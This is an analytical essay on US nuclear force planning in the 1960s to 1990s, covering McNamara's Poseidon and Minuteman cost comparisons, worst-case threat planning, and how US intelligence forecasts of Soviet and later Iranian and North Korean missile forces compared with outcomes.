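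| Missile | In the inventory | On alert and reliable | Surviving if the Soviets destroy 10% of land-based missiles | Surviving if they destroy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | 5.6 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Polaris A-3 | 9.2 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Improved Capability Missile | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 38.0 |
| Minuteman II | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 44.0 |

The unit is almost certainly millions of dollars. McNamara used that unit in a similar table in 1966, with somewhat higher figures. In that unit, a Minuteman II, which carried 1,500 pounds, would cost about $4.7 million over ten years. That is plausible, because McNamara's budget for the whole Minuteman force came to about $3.5 million per missile over five years.

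To get the cost of a surviving payload, he divided the cost on alert by the survival fraction. For Minuteman II, 4.4 ÷ 0.9 is 4.9, and 4.4 ÷ 0.1 is 44. Poseidon costs 12.5 either way, because he assumed that the Soviets could not destroy submarines at sea. The two missiles cost the same when

4.4 ÷ survival fraction = 12.5

which gives a survival fraction of about 0.35. If more than 35 percent of the Minutemen survive, Minuteman is the cheaper way to deliver payload, and if fewer survive, Poseidon is. For the Air Force's new missile the break-even point is 3.8 ÷ 12.5, or about 0.30.

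Poseidon would have been a poor buy against the expected Soviet force, since it cost two and a half times as much as Minuteman. But if the force was greater than expected, Minuteman cost three and a half times as much as Poseidon. The assumed accuracy of Soviet warheads could by itself determine which missile was the better buy. In the example above, 72 percent of the Minutemen survive the less accurate attack, and each thousand pounds of surviving payload costs about $6 million. That cost rises to about $35 million after the more accurate attack.

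The choice was much less sensitive to the assumption that every submarine would survive. If the Soviets could destroy 90 percent of the land-based missiles, Poseidon would still cost less than the Air Force's missile as long as a third of the submarines at sea survived. McNamara acknowledged that a breakthrough in Soviet anti-submarine warfare would favor land-based missiles, but the breakthrough would have had to be large.

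McNamara was more worried about whether the submarines would receive the order to fire. Those in the Atlantic depended mainly on two very vulnerable radio transmitters and a command post at Norfolk, Virginia. The cost table counts a missile as surviving even if nobody can tell its crew to launch it. He wanted to study the problem further before relying more heavily on submarines.

The comparison also left out the cost of the existing submarines and Minuteman sites. This was correct, because the government had already spent that money, but it means the figures apply only to new missiles in existing submarines. Adding more submarines would have cost a good deal more.

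The table helps to choose a weapon but doesn't show that the United States needed one. Against the expected threat, it needed no additional payload. The case for Poseidon as a way of preserving assured destruction therefore depended on the greater-than-expected threat, and on a wish to meet it without relying on bombers. In 1966 McNamara wrote that the recommended missiles and the planned bombers together would be "clearly adequate" even against the most extreme threat.

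### Buying time instead of weapons

McNamara wanted to be able to build a complete answer in time if a threat he thought unlikely appeared, rather than build one in advance. Whether he could wait depended on how long before deployment American intelligence would notice a Soviet program and how long the United States would then need to respond.

Experience suggested three to four years' warning of Soviet programs of this type, though McNamara thought it might be much shorter for MIRVs. Poseidon would take almost five years, from November 1965 to August 1970. If he waited for evidence before starting, he might be one or two years late, so he recommended full development at once. But he did not yet have to decide whether to produce the missile, or for how many submarines.

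The planners compared 1969, 1970 and 1971 as dates for Poseidon to enter service. On their schedule, the American force would begin to fall short in July 1971. McNamara chose 1970, which he thought gave an ample margin against such an unlikely threat. A year earlier he had recommended developing Poseidon with no fixed date, so a hypothetical threat was now determining the program's schedule.

He treated penetration aids in the same way. He asked for money to develop them and for $30 million to start production, but wanted to hold the $30 million in reserve until he decided to use it. In 1966 he listed further options and the price of keeping them open. For about $240 million, for example, the Pentagon could prepare to defend Minuteman with interceptors in the early 1970s, a defense that would cost about $5.3 billion in total. For $86 million it could order the parts that took longest to make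 for ten or twenty missile-carrying ships disguised as merchant vessels. The ships would cost between $1.4 and $2.6 billion. He did not think it necessary to commit to any of these options.

With an option like this, the government pays a few percent of a weapon's price, much like an insurance premium, and pays the rest only if it needs the weapon. Commissioning a study was another cheap hedge. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara ordered one, STRAT-X, on 1 November 1966, which compared possible American responses to a Soviet ABM system and to Soviet threats to the retaliatory force.

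Poseidon was a different kind of option, because most of the expected cost came before the decision on production. McNamara put development at $1.1 billion, about 60 percent of the total, and the installation of 352 missiles on 22 submarines at $700 million. Once the development money was spent, the rest would look like a bargain. The $700 million estimate was also far too low. In 1968 the Pentagon planned to spend $1.3 billion in a single year to buy 181 missiles and convert six submarines. That is about $7 million per missile, compared with $2 million in the 1965 estimate, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same items.

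### From option to purchase

McNamara soon used the option, recommending in his 1966 memorandum that the United States produce Poseidon and put it on 31 submarines, at a cost of $3.2 billion over five years. He still had no evidence of Soviet MIRVs, Soviet penetration aids, or the technology needed for highly accurate warheads.

He did have more evidence of an ABM system. The Soviets were building one around Moscow, and another across the northwest of the country that might be meant to stop missiles, bombers, or both. American analysts expected the Moscow system to have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971, and perhaps 128. The planners imagined a system with 4,275 reliable interceptors by mid-1972, at least 33 for each launcher expected at Moscow, although those launchers might have been able to reload.

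This evidence was not enough by McNamara's own reasoning of a year earlier, when he wrote that the United States would answer an ABM system without MIRVs by adding penetration aids to its missiles. Now he recommended both Poseidon and penetration aids for Minuteman, because he could not rule out a very large Soviet ABM system. Late that year, he wrote in *Production and Deployment of the Nike-X* that planners must assume the Soviets would have "some sort of an ABM system around their major cities" by the early 1970s, which made half of the imagined threat a planning assumption. He based this assumption partly on the Soviets' past fondness for defenses.

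An article in The New York Review of Books later accused pessimistic officials in Washington of treating worst-case predictions as the probable figures. The criticism does not fit the 1965 memorandum, in which McNamara repeatedly called the threat unlikely, but it better describes what happened to the ABM half of the threat over the following year.

There was still a reasonable argument for starting production early. McNamara thought that if the Soviets began work on MIRVs at once, they could have them in service by 1971 or 1972, and that he would probably see tests about two years before. At six submarines a year, the pace later planned for 1970, the Navy would need more than five years to convert all 31, so waiting for those tests would have left too little time to convert them all. But this was a better reason to start early than to commit to 31 submarines, since the Pentagon could have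 converted a few each year and stopped if no Soviet MIRV appeared.

Poseidon would also carry MIRVs, so the United States was building its own MIRV to prepare for a Soviet one it had not seen.

### The price of a Soviet response

McNamara used another imagined force, which he called Threat III, to decide whether the United States should deploy Nike-X, the ABM system the Army wanted. Threat III was the force the Soviets might build in response. It included penetration aids, an ABM system for 25 Soviet cities, and 1,550 ICBMs by 1975, compared with 740 in an extrapolation of the intelligence estimates.

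The table compares the costs for 1966 to 1975, in billions of dollars, and the number of Americans who would die if the Soviets struck first in 1975. The third and fourth rows include bomber defenses and a Nike-X defense of 20 American cities.

| Soviet force and American defenses | Cost of assured destruction | Cost of limiting damage | American deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated force, existing civil defense program | 16.8 | 1.4 | 130–135 million |
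| Extrapolated force, full program of fallout shelters | 16.8 | 3.6 | 110–115 million |
| Extrapolated force, Nike-X | 16.8 | 28.1 | 80–95 million |
| Threat III, Nike-X | 28.5 | 24.8 | 105–110 million |

Threat III raises the cost of assured destruction by $11.7 billion, or 70 percent, because the United States would have to absorb a much heavier attack and then get the same payload past a Soviet defense. The cost of limiting damage falls slightly, probably because some of the additional missiles would serve both purposes. Overall, the United States would spend $8.4 billion more and lose 15 to 25 million more people than if the Soviets had not reacted.

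The comparison with fallout shelters is even less favorable to Nike-X. Without Nike-X or a Soviet response, shelters would hold deaths to between 110 and 115 million, at a total cost of $20.4 billion. With Nike-X and Threat III, the country would spend $53.3 billion and lose between 105 and 110 million people.

McNamara had assumed that the Soviets would build the larger force in response to American defenses, so the additional $11.7 billion was part of the cost of building those defenses, not the cost of guarding against Soviet ambition. A budget that listed only the interceptors and radars would have left it out.

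This argument depended on a guess about Soviet behavior. In 1965 McNamara called the Soviet response the "great uncertainty" that dominated the problem, and acknowledged that it might be smaller or larger than in Threat III. Late in 1966 he wrote that the Soviets "would be forced to react" by enlarging their offensive force, because they needed a deterrent as much as the United States did. This was plausible, but he had not observed such a reaction, and he had not observed a Soviet MIRV either.

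### Did the method save money?

For the five fiscal years from 1967 to 1971, the armed services proposed strategic programs costing $50.5 billion. McNamara recommended $27.3 billion, and the breakdown shows that his cuts were mainly to proposed defenses.

| Billions of dollars, fiscal years 1967–71 | Services' proposal | McNamara's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive forces | 20.6 | 19.1 |
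| Defensive forces | 30.0 | 8.2 |
| Total | 50.5 | 27.3 |

About 94 percent of the difference came from defensive forces, and most of that from two programs he rejected: $12 billion to deploy Nike-X and $6.6 billion for a new fighter to intercept bombers. He cut the services' proposal for offensive forces by only $1.5 billion, and his own figure was about $600 million higher than the previously approved plan. These totals exclude the $1.1 billion for developing Poseidon.

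The savings therefore came more from Threat III than from the MIRV and ABM threat, which helped to add a weapon. Measuring restraint against the services' proposals also tends to overstate it, since according to Smith the services had padded their requests in 1961 because they expected to bargain.

Still, planning against a specific threat did help McNamara turn down some offensive weapons. Uncertainty about Soviet plans was no longer enough to justify a bigger missile. A general had to show that the missile would deal with the specified threat more cheaply than the alternatives. The Air Force's Improved Capability Missile failed that test, and McNamara declined to spend $1.3 billion on developing it. He also kept the Minuteman force at 1,000. By December 1966, according to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966), he and the Joint Chiefs disagreed on only five major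 issues. These included three strategic weapons he had resisted (the ABM system, a new bomber and a new ICBM) but not Poseidon.

The planned number of warheads grew even though the number of missiles was held down. Minuteman III, the version with MIRVs, carried three warheads. In 1965 McNamara planned to have 300 Minuteman IIIs among the 1,000 Minutemen, and in 1966 he raised this to 400. By 1968 the plan was 570. With three warheads on each Minuteman III and one on each of the others, the planned total rose from 1,600 to 2,140 with no additional silos.

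This increase had other reasons besides the imagined threat. McNamara approved Minuteman III mainly to improve the existing force. The Pentagon's research director later told the Senate that the idea of MIRVs dated from 1961 and 1962, when planners had counted more aiming points than they had Minutemen. Poseidon is much more closely linked to the greater-than-expected threat, because McNamara explicitly tied its schedule to that threat.

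### The method in 1968

By the summer of 1968 the Pentagon had made the greater-than-expected threat a regular part of its planning. In his letter, Clifford described a set of tables that the department used as the starting point for all its calculations about strategic forces. Analysts tested 14 combinations of possible American forces against a greater-than-expected threat for each of the next ten years. The Pentagon designed the threat itself, then asked the CIA to comment on it so that intelligence officers could object if it was absurd.

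Clifford's letter also contains the clearest defense of the method. Analysts tested the deterrent against extreme cases because it had to work under any conditions. They used likely cases, and took account of how the Soviets might respond, to judge how far the country could limit the damage from a war. Using different cases for the two purposes kept extreme assumptions from spreading to every part of the budget. No amount of money would have been enough to defend cities against the extreme cases.

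*Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (Clifford, 1968), the annual memorandum of 29 July, shows how the analysts used the method to reject or postpone weapons. The Joint Chiefs recommended a program costing $86.8 billion over five years, and Clifford recommended $49.3 billion. He wanted to put off buying one kind of penetration aid for Minuteman III until there was evidence of a Soviet defense it would help defeat, and he took the same approach to a new missile for the bombers. He rejected a prototype missile-carrying ship because the country did not need more payload on a crash schedule. He also rejected an advanced ICBM that would have cost $9.1 billion over ten years because he found it little better than Minuteman.

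In some cases, then, the Pentagon was willing to wait for evidence. But Clifford kept the plan for 31 Poseidon submarines, which would cost $3.9 billion over the five years, even though he concluded that existing forces were more than adequate against the expected threat. He also thought the Soviet program reflected a belief that neither side could take away the other's deterrent. If he was right, the Soviets were not trying to build the force that the Pentagon was planning against.

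Planning this way also made intelligence less useful. In May 1969 a Colonel Wood prepared a paper on what the government needed to know about the Soviet ABM system. According to the covering memorandum in *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969), he found little need for more information, with some exceptions. The United States had already built or planned enough forces to overwhelm a far larger ABM system than intelligence analysts now expected. This was reassuring for a commander, since a mistake in the estimate could no longer endanger the deterrent. But it also meant that evidence of a weaker Soviet defense would not justify reducing the force until the government decided it no longer needed protection against the stronger defense it had imagined.

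## Were later estimates too high as well?

U.S. intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet ICBMs were too low for most of the 1960s, while the Pentagon was testing its forces against a Soviet threat it did not expect. After the missile gap, however, many Americans came to believe that intelligence estimates were always too high.

### The missiles the agencies did not expect

In October 1965 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 500 to 800 ICBM launchers by mid-1970. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff puts the actual number at 1,371, which is 71 percent above the top of that range. He gives the same number for November 1970, so the mid-year total may have been somewhat lower. But the Soviets already had 858 launchers in mid-1969, more than the agencies' highest estimate for a year later.

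The agencies had been making similar forecasts for some time. In 1963 they expected 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1969, and in 1964 they moved the date for the same range to mid-1970, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. They had some reason to expect slower growth, because the Soviet force had stopped growing at a little over 200 launchers. The Soviets were pausing between one generation of missiles and the next. The agencies wrote that 700 launchers would be likely only if the Soviets began deploying a new, small ICBM at a rapid rate in about 1967. The Soviets began rapidly deploying such a missile, the SS-11, in 1966 and reached about 700 launchers in 1967, three years before the date in the 1964 forecast.

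Satellite photographs kept the estimates accurate for a year or two ahead, because analysts could see silos under construction. Beyond that, they had to judge where the Soviets would stop. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) records that in March 1963 they saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to "outstrip or even match" American numbers. The agencies expected the Soviets to settle for roughly a few hundred protected missiles, which would be enough to deter an attack. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted deterrence and was building more than a thousand. The agencies did not accept until 1969 that the Soviets wanted at least rough parity.

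Analysts who had assumed during the missile gap that the Soviets wanted to destroy the American bomber force later assumed a more modest aim and so forecast fewer launchers. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* concludes that the agencies underestimated Soviet launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them in the previous decade. But the later error was much smaller as a share of the actual force. A forecast of 800 launchers when the real number is 1,371 is about two-fifths too low, whereas even the low end of the agreed forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times the real number.

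### Did the high case cover the surprise?

Late in 1966 McNamara told President Johnson that the Soviets were deploying protected ICBMs faster than the previous year's National Intelligence Estimate had forecast, but not faster than the "higher than expected" case that the American defense program was based on. The forecast for the number of new SS-9 and SS-11 missiles in mid-1968 had risen in one year from 300–360 to 450–540. The agencies now expected 800 to 1,100 ICBMs of all types by mid-1971, but the Soviets reached about 1,450 that year.

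This was a success for the method, since the government had already planned for a larger force and did not need a crash program. But the success was temporary. The supposed worst case that planners projected in 1965 for mid-1972 had too few launchers and far too much advanced technology. They assumed 800 Soviet ICBMs, or 650 if the Soviets also had MIRVs, but CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* estimated that the Soviets had 1,527 launchers on 1 October 1972. The planners also allowed for up to 3,000 independently aimed warheads and more than 4,000 long-range ABM interceptors, while the Soviets actually had no MIRVs and fewer than 100 such interceptors.

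The additional launchers were also less dangerous to American forces than one would expect from their number. Most held SS-11s, which McNamara considered too inaccurate and too small to be of much use against Minuteman silos. *Force Structure* (Kitchen, 1966), a State Department analysis, concluded that the Soviets were developing a secure force for retaliation. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967), the national security adviser called the situation "not alarming" but expected someone to exploit it in the 1968 election.

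### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Albert Wohlstetter (1974) tested the claim that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces. Wohlstetter was a strategist who had warned in the 1950s, while at RAND, that American bombers were vulnerable. He compared the long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the Defense Secretary's annual Posture Statements from 1962 to 1971 with what the Soviets had deployed by the forecast dates.

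Wohlstetter preferred the Posture Statements because their forecasts were precise and the Secretary used them to justify weapons. Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, mistakenly describes the statements as intelligence reports. The Secretary had said that the top of his range was higher than the highest figure in the NIEs, which should have made underestimates harder to find.

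| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of range, as a share of the actual number | High end, as a share of the actual number | Forecasts whose high end was too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 2 |

The middle of the range was too high in only two of the 51 cases, and the low end never was. Even these figures make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the totals include missiles that the Soviets had already deployed or begun to install when the forecast was made. Wohlstetter therefore also compared forecast and actual additions. On average, the Soviets added three times as many ICBMs and twice as many submarine missiles as the middle forecasts implied.

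He left out short-range forecasts that covered only launchers already under construction. Those were very accurate, on average 3 percent too low for ICBMs and 2 percent too high for submarine missiles. Leaving them out was fair, since new weapons take years to build and a government has to decide on them before it can see the forces they will face.

The ICBM result does not depend on his choice of source, because the NIEs of the same years were also too low. But the 51 forecasts were not all independent. All 11 ICBM forecasts concerned the same Soviet build-up, so one mistaken belief about where it would stop could have made them all too low. The bomber forecasts were low because the Secretary expected the Soviets to retire old aircraft that they kept, which is a less worrying mistake.

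### The forecasts he left out

*Foreign Policy* printed several replies with the second part of Wohlstetter's study, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974). Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two critics of American arms policy, called the theory of "invariable" overestimation a straw man. This was only partly fair, because some of Wohlstetter's opponents did hold something close to it, and *The New York Review of Books* replied to him that the previous twenty years showed "quite the reverse" of consistent underestimation. Wohlstetter's own view was milder than that reply implied. He thought officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low, and occasionally got it right.

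Halperin and Stone argued more convincingly that Wohlstetter's selection of forecasts was too narrow. He had counted missiles and bombers, but the threat also depended on accuracy, MIRVs and defenses, and forecasts of those had been too high. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said that the Soviets could have MIRVs by mid-1971 if they chose the most ambitious approach, but their first MIRVed missiles entered service in 1975. McNamara had assumed for planning purposes that the Soviets would have an ABM system around their major cities by the early 1970s, but they never defended any city except Moscow. In 1967 he also said that China might test a space rocket or long-range missile by the end of that year. According to Halperin and Stone, China did not test a long-range missile until 1973.

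Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who largely agreed with Wohlstetter, gave more detail on the ABM error. He recalled a forecast of some 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. He added that the Soviets had tested an early system against both aircraft and missiles, so the forecast had some basis. He thought they dropped the plan because American MIRVs and penetration aids would have defeated it. If so, the forecast was wrong partly because the United States had acted on it, although Nitze offered no Soviet evidence for his explanation.

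Wohlstetter had chosen the Posture Statements because the Secretary used them to justify weapons. By that standard, the omitted forecasts of Soviet ABMs and MIRVs were the most important, because the Pentagon used them to justify its own MIRVs and ABM system. Wohlstetter was not wholly to blame for leaving them out. Halperin and Stone complained that the Pentagon had declassified only the forecasts of missile and bomber numbers, and they filed a request for the rest.

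The estimators also faced political pressure to raise the MIRV estimate. In June 1969 the agencies wrote in a draft NIE that a new version of the SS-9 did not carry MIRVs, which contradicted a public statement by Laird. Garthoff writes that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked the head of the CIA to "clarify" the passage. The estimators changed the wording but kept the finding, and within about a year every agency accepted it.

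### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics were using the underestimates as an argument against the agencies. Several members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the recent NIEs were complacent about Soviet weapons and aims. They proposed that a group of more skeptical outsiders write a competing estimate from the same secret data the official estimators used. William Colby, the head of the CIA, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Two panels studied the technical questions of missile accuracy and air defense. The third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives, and "Team B" usually refers to its report.

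In the text published in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), Pipes's panel argued that the NIEs treated deterrence and the ability to fight a nuclear war as alternatives, whereas the Soviets thought the two went together. According to the panel, Soviet leaders believed the best way to paralyze American nuclear forces was to ensure that any nuclear war would end as favorably as possible for the Soviet Union. The panel thought that if deterrence failed, these leaders might seriously expect to fight and win.

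Team B's criticism of the agencies' method had some merit. The agencies had predicted too few ICBMs partly because they thought the Soviets would be satisfied with what many Americans considered enough. In their NIE that December, the agencies accepted that the Soviets were striving for the ability to fight and survive a nuclear war. But Team B went much further, concluding that within ten years the Soviets might expect enough superiority for "a dramatically more aggressive pursuit of their hegemonic objectives".

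Preparing to win a war is weak evidence of aggressive intent. In *Team B*, his defense of the exercise ten years later, Pipes recalled an American official's remark that a man in his job ought to be impeached if he failed to prepare to win a war. Pipes noted that few people had objected, because the remark seemed obvious. If any responsible official would prepare to win, Soviet preparations do not show that Soviet leaders were unusually aggressive.

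The panel's claims about weapons are easier to check. It expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and they had 235. It also overestimated the Backfire's range, which made a bomber intended for Europe and Asia look like a threat to the United States. It predicted a mobile ABM system that never appeared. It criticized the agencies for expecting few SS-16 mobile ICBMs, but by Garthoff's account the Soviets deployed none. It thought the Soviet economy would not restrain the military build-up, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. The panel found no evidence that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without sound, and took the lack of evidence as a bad sign. Air Force intelligence had reasoned the same way in 1961 about missile sites that had not been found.

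Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE were wrong. He is a severe critic of the exercise, but the bomber and missile counts do not depend on his opinion. Soviet aims are harder to establish. History News Network describes later interviews in which Soviet officials recalled a sense of inferiority and said that their military models assumed a NATO first strike. Retired officials have reasons to remember their plans as defensive, but Soviet intelligence did begin an exceptional alert for a Western surprise attack in 1981, which is hard to reconcile with leaders confident of their superiority.

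### A window of vulnerability

Team B had little direct influence on the NIEs, according to Garthoff, though its conclusions quickly leaked to the press. The official estimates rose mainly because American analysts misjudged Soviet tests, in late 1977 and early 1978, of improved versions of two large missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. The analysts thought the missiles were more accurate than they were, and did not discover the error until 1983.

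The earlier silo calculations suggest that a modest error in estimating missile accuracy can make a safe missile force look vulnerable. In 1974 the agencies expected a high threat to Minuteman between 1981 and 1985. They changed the date to 1980 or 1981 in 1978, and to the early 1990s in the mid-1980s. Meanwhile many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" that would last until the United States deployed new missiles later in the 1980s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) questions whether the Soviets could have exploited it even if they had been able to destroy the ICBMs, given how uncertain such an attack would be and how many other weapons the United States had.

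Other estimates were also too high. In every year from 1978 to 1985, the lowest official forecast of Soviet warheads exceeded the number the Soviets deployed. In every year from 1974 to 1986, the agencies expected the Soviets to modernize their forces faster than they did. From 1976 they thought Soviet defense spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, but CIA analysts concluded in 1982 that it had grown by only about 2 percent a year and that weapons purchases had barely grown.

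### Five years to an ICBM

In July 1998 a commission that Congress had set up under former Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned of new missile powers. Thielmann writes for the Arms Control Association that the commission concluded several of them could develop and deploy ICBMs within five years. In the report itself, the commission counted the five years from a country's decision to acquire an ICBM, and it warned that the United States might not learn of that decision for several years.

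Events that summer made the warning seem timely. A week after the report, Iran tested the Shahab-3, which had a range of roughly 800 miles. In August, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The launch failed to put a satellite in orbit, but it showed that North Korea could build a multistage rocket. Neither country had tested an ICBM.

In their 1999 NIE, the agencies were less alarmist than the commission and said what was most likely as well as what was possible. But they put the possibilities first. One of the opening points was that Iran "could test an ICBM" in the second half of the next decade, with Russian help. Thielmann considers this another example of giving the most prominence to the worst case.

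Neither country had an ICBM by 2003. North Korea first tested one in July 2017, nineteen years after the report, and has tested several larger ones since. Iran put a small satellite into orbit in 2009, using some of the same technology as an ICBM, but it had not tested an ICBM by the end of the decade the NIE covered, or by 2024.

The commission was wrong by a wide margin if the five years began in 1998. If they began with a secret decision, nobody can say when they ended, so the warning is almost impossible to refute. The NIE's "could" is just as hard to refute, because a country that does not test a missile may still have been able to test one. However, the report's warning about North Korea eventually proved right, so dismissing the danger altogether would also have been a mistake.

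### When estimates were high and when they were low

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960: 140–200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 | 4 | Too high |
| February 1960: 250 medium- and intermediate-range launchers by mid-1961, then no growth | Peak of 709 in the mid-1960s | Too low |
| October 1965: 500–800 ICBM launchers by mid-1970 | About 1,371 | Too low |
| October 1966: 800–1,100 ICBM launchers by mid-1971 | About 1,450 during 1971 | Too low |
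| Late 1960s: up to 7,000 ABM launchers | Fewer than 100 by 1974 | Too high |
| 1970: MIRVs possible by mid-1971 | In service in 1975 | Too early |
| 1972: new heavy bomber in 1978 | 1988 | Too early |
| 1976, Team B: 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 | Too high |
| 1998: ICBMs possible in several new countries within five years | First North Korean test in 2017 | Too early, if counted from 1998 |
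| 1999: Iranian ICBM test possible in 2005–2009 | None | Possibility not realized |

Estimates were most often too high for weapons the Soviets had not yet deployed. Analysts had no construction rate to go by, so they relied on what the Soviets could build, what they seemed to need, or what American engineers were developing. Forecasts of what the Soviets could build were easy to defend and hard to check. Estimates were too low mainly for weapons the Soviets were already building in quantity, when analysts expected the program to end sooner than it did.

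Halperin and Stone described a similar sequence, in which American analysts were slow to believe that the Soviets could make a technical breakthrough, then too quick to expect mass production, and finally surprised by how long production lasted. American estimates of Soviet ICBMs fit this description well.

The agencies also underestimated Soviet weapons aimed at Europe. Even during the missile gap, they greatly underestimated medium-range missiles, and Wohlstetter calculated that by 1963 this error roughly canceled the overestimate of ICBMs. American analysts were worried about attacks on the United States and assumed that the Soviets had the same priorities, but the Soviets were worried about American and allied forces close to their borders.

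The Backfire does not fit the pattern, because it was already in production when Team B overestimated it. Reactions to earlier mistakes may explain more. Wohlstetter thought that a public error encouraged a swing to the opposite extreme. The low forecasts of the 1960s followed the embarrassment of the missile gap, and the high forecasts of the late 1970s followed a decade of underestimates. Two swings are not much evidence, but in both cases analysts had also changed their view of Soviet intentions, which satellites could not photograph.

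## Is it rational to plan for the worst, and does it feed an arms race?

American forecasts of Soviet forces were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low, so a planner who bought exactly enough for the forecast ran a real risk of buying too little. McNamara did not want to take that risk. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) quotes him advising Kennedy in December 1962 to take the requirement "and double it and buy it".

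Planning for the worst can be rational. A country with too many missiles has wasted money, but one with too few may invite an attack. It also can't make up a shortage quickly. The Poseidon missile, for example, took almost five years to develop and deploy. If having too few missiles is so much worse than having too many, it makes sense to err more often on the side of too many.

### How much caution is enough?

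Shopkeepers have a similar problem when deciding how much to stock. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a gift shop buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80, and clears any leftovers at $40. Each missed sale therefore costs the shop $25, and each leftover costs it $15. The owner should increase the order until the chance of having enough ornaments reaches 25 ÷ (25 + 15), or 62.5 percent. Beyond that point, the expected loss on another ornament exceeds the expected profit.

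The same reasoning applies to any stock that someone must order before knowing how much he will need. To minimize expected cost, he should plan to the percentile given by

shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

where both costs are per unit. If a missing weapon costs 19 times as much as a surplus one, the planner should buy enough to cover 95 percent of the possibilities. In the table, the number of weapons the country will turn out to need follows a bell curve with an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200 (invented figures).

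| Shortage cost ÷ surplus cost | Percentile to plan for | Weapons to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 80 | 1,168 |
| 19 | 95 | 1,329 |
| 99 | 99 | 1,465 |
| 999 | 99.9 | 1,618 |

On these figures, buying 2,000 weapons, as McNamara's advice would imply, makes sense only if a shortage is more than three million times as bad as a surplus. But this depends heavily on how uncertain the planner is. If the standard deviation is 600 instead of 200, the 95th percentile is about 1,990, and doubling is about right. Some forecasts were that far off. The Soviet ICBM force of 1970 was about twice the middle of the range that the agencies had forecast in 1965.

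The shopkeeper's rule does not fit nuclear weapons perfectly, since it assumes a single order, whereas a government can buy some weapons now and more later. McNamara's options of 1965 and 1966 were valuable because a planner who can respond in time to new evidence needs a smaller margin today.

The rule also assumes that every missing weapon does the same harm. By McNamara's own figures, going from 1,000 Minutemen to 1,200 would have added only two percentage points to the share of the Soviet population killed, even in the pessimistic case. It is hard to believe that a Soviet leader would have attacked because of that difference. A shortage might be catastrophic if it left the United States almost unable to retaliate, but that does not make the thousandth missile as valuable as the hundredth.

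Finally, the planner should apply the safety margin only once, to the total. Suppose the requirement is the sum of three independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 100 weapons. Planning to the 95th percentile of the total adds 285 weapons to the average. If three offices each plan to the 95th percentile of their own part, each choice looks reasonable on its own, but together they add 493.

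### Why the worst case has no natural limit

Planning to a high percentile limits the threat a planner has to prepare for, because the planner must say how likely a threat is and how much harm being unprepared would do. Planning for the worst conceivable threat has no such limit, since anyone can imagine another thousand enemy warheads, or more accurate ones.

The two are the same only if a shortage would do infinite harm. The formula then gives the 100th percentile, and the planner must prepare for every possible threat. McNamara sometimes talked this way about assured destruction, but he declined to prepare for the most extreme threats.

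In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), given in San Francisco on 18 September, McNamara said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. This is better than the worst conceivable case, but he did not say how likely a threat had to be to count as plausible. If one official draws the line at one chance in 20 and another at one in 1,000, their force requirements will differ by almost 300 weapons in the example above. Their disagreement is about how much risk to accept, though they may think it is about the Soviet Union.

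### When the rival is cautious too

If one government orders more missiles, a rival might well want more too. McNamara made this argument in the same speech in which he recommended planning for the worst plausible case. He said that whatever either side intended, its actions, "or even realistically potential actions", would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He called this the action-reaction phenomenon and blamed it for the arms race.

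The two halves of the speech are in tension. If each side must prepare for what the other could plausibly build, it must react to weapons the other has not built and may never build. The other side must then assume the worst about the resulting forces. This can happen even if neither side wants war or superiority.

According to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, McNamara's main example was that the Soviets would answer a heavy American ABM system with more missiles, an argument he had already used inside the government. He had also made it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit that June, and the National Security Archive describes Kosygin as "bemused". Yet McNamara used the September speech to announce that the United States would deploy a smaller ABM system against China. He also warned of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons, meaning that once a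 weapon worked well, people from many directions pressed the government to buy more of it than it needed. This domestic pressure would drive the arms race even if the Soviets did nothing.

Jervis (1978) describes the general problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He points out that governments that don't understand this will think more weapons cost only money, and will believe that when in doubt they can "play it safe" by buying more.

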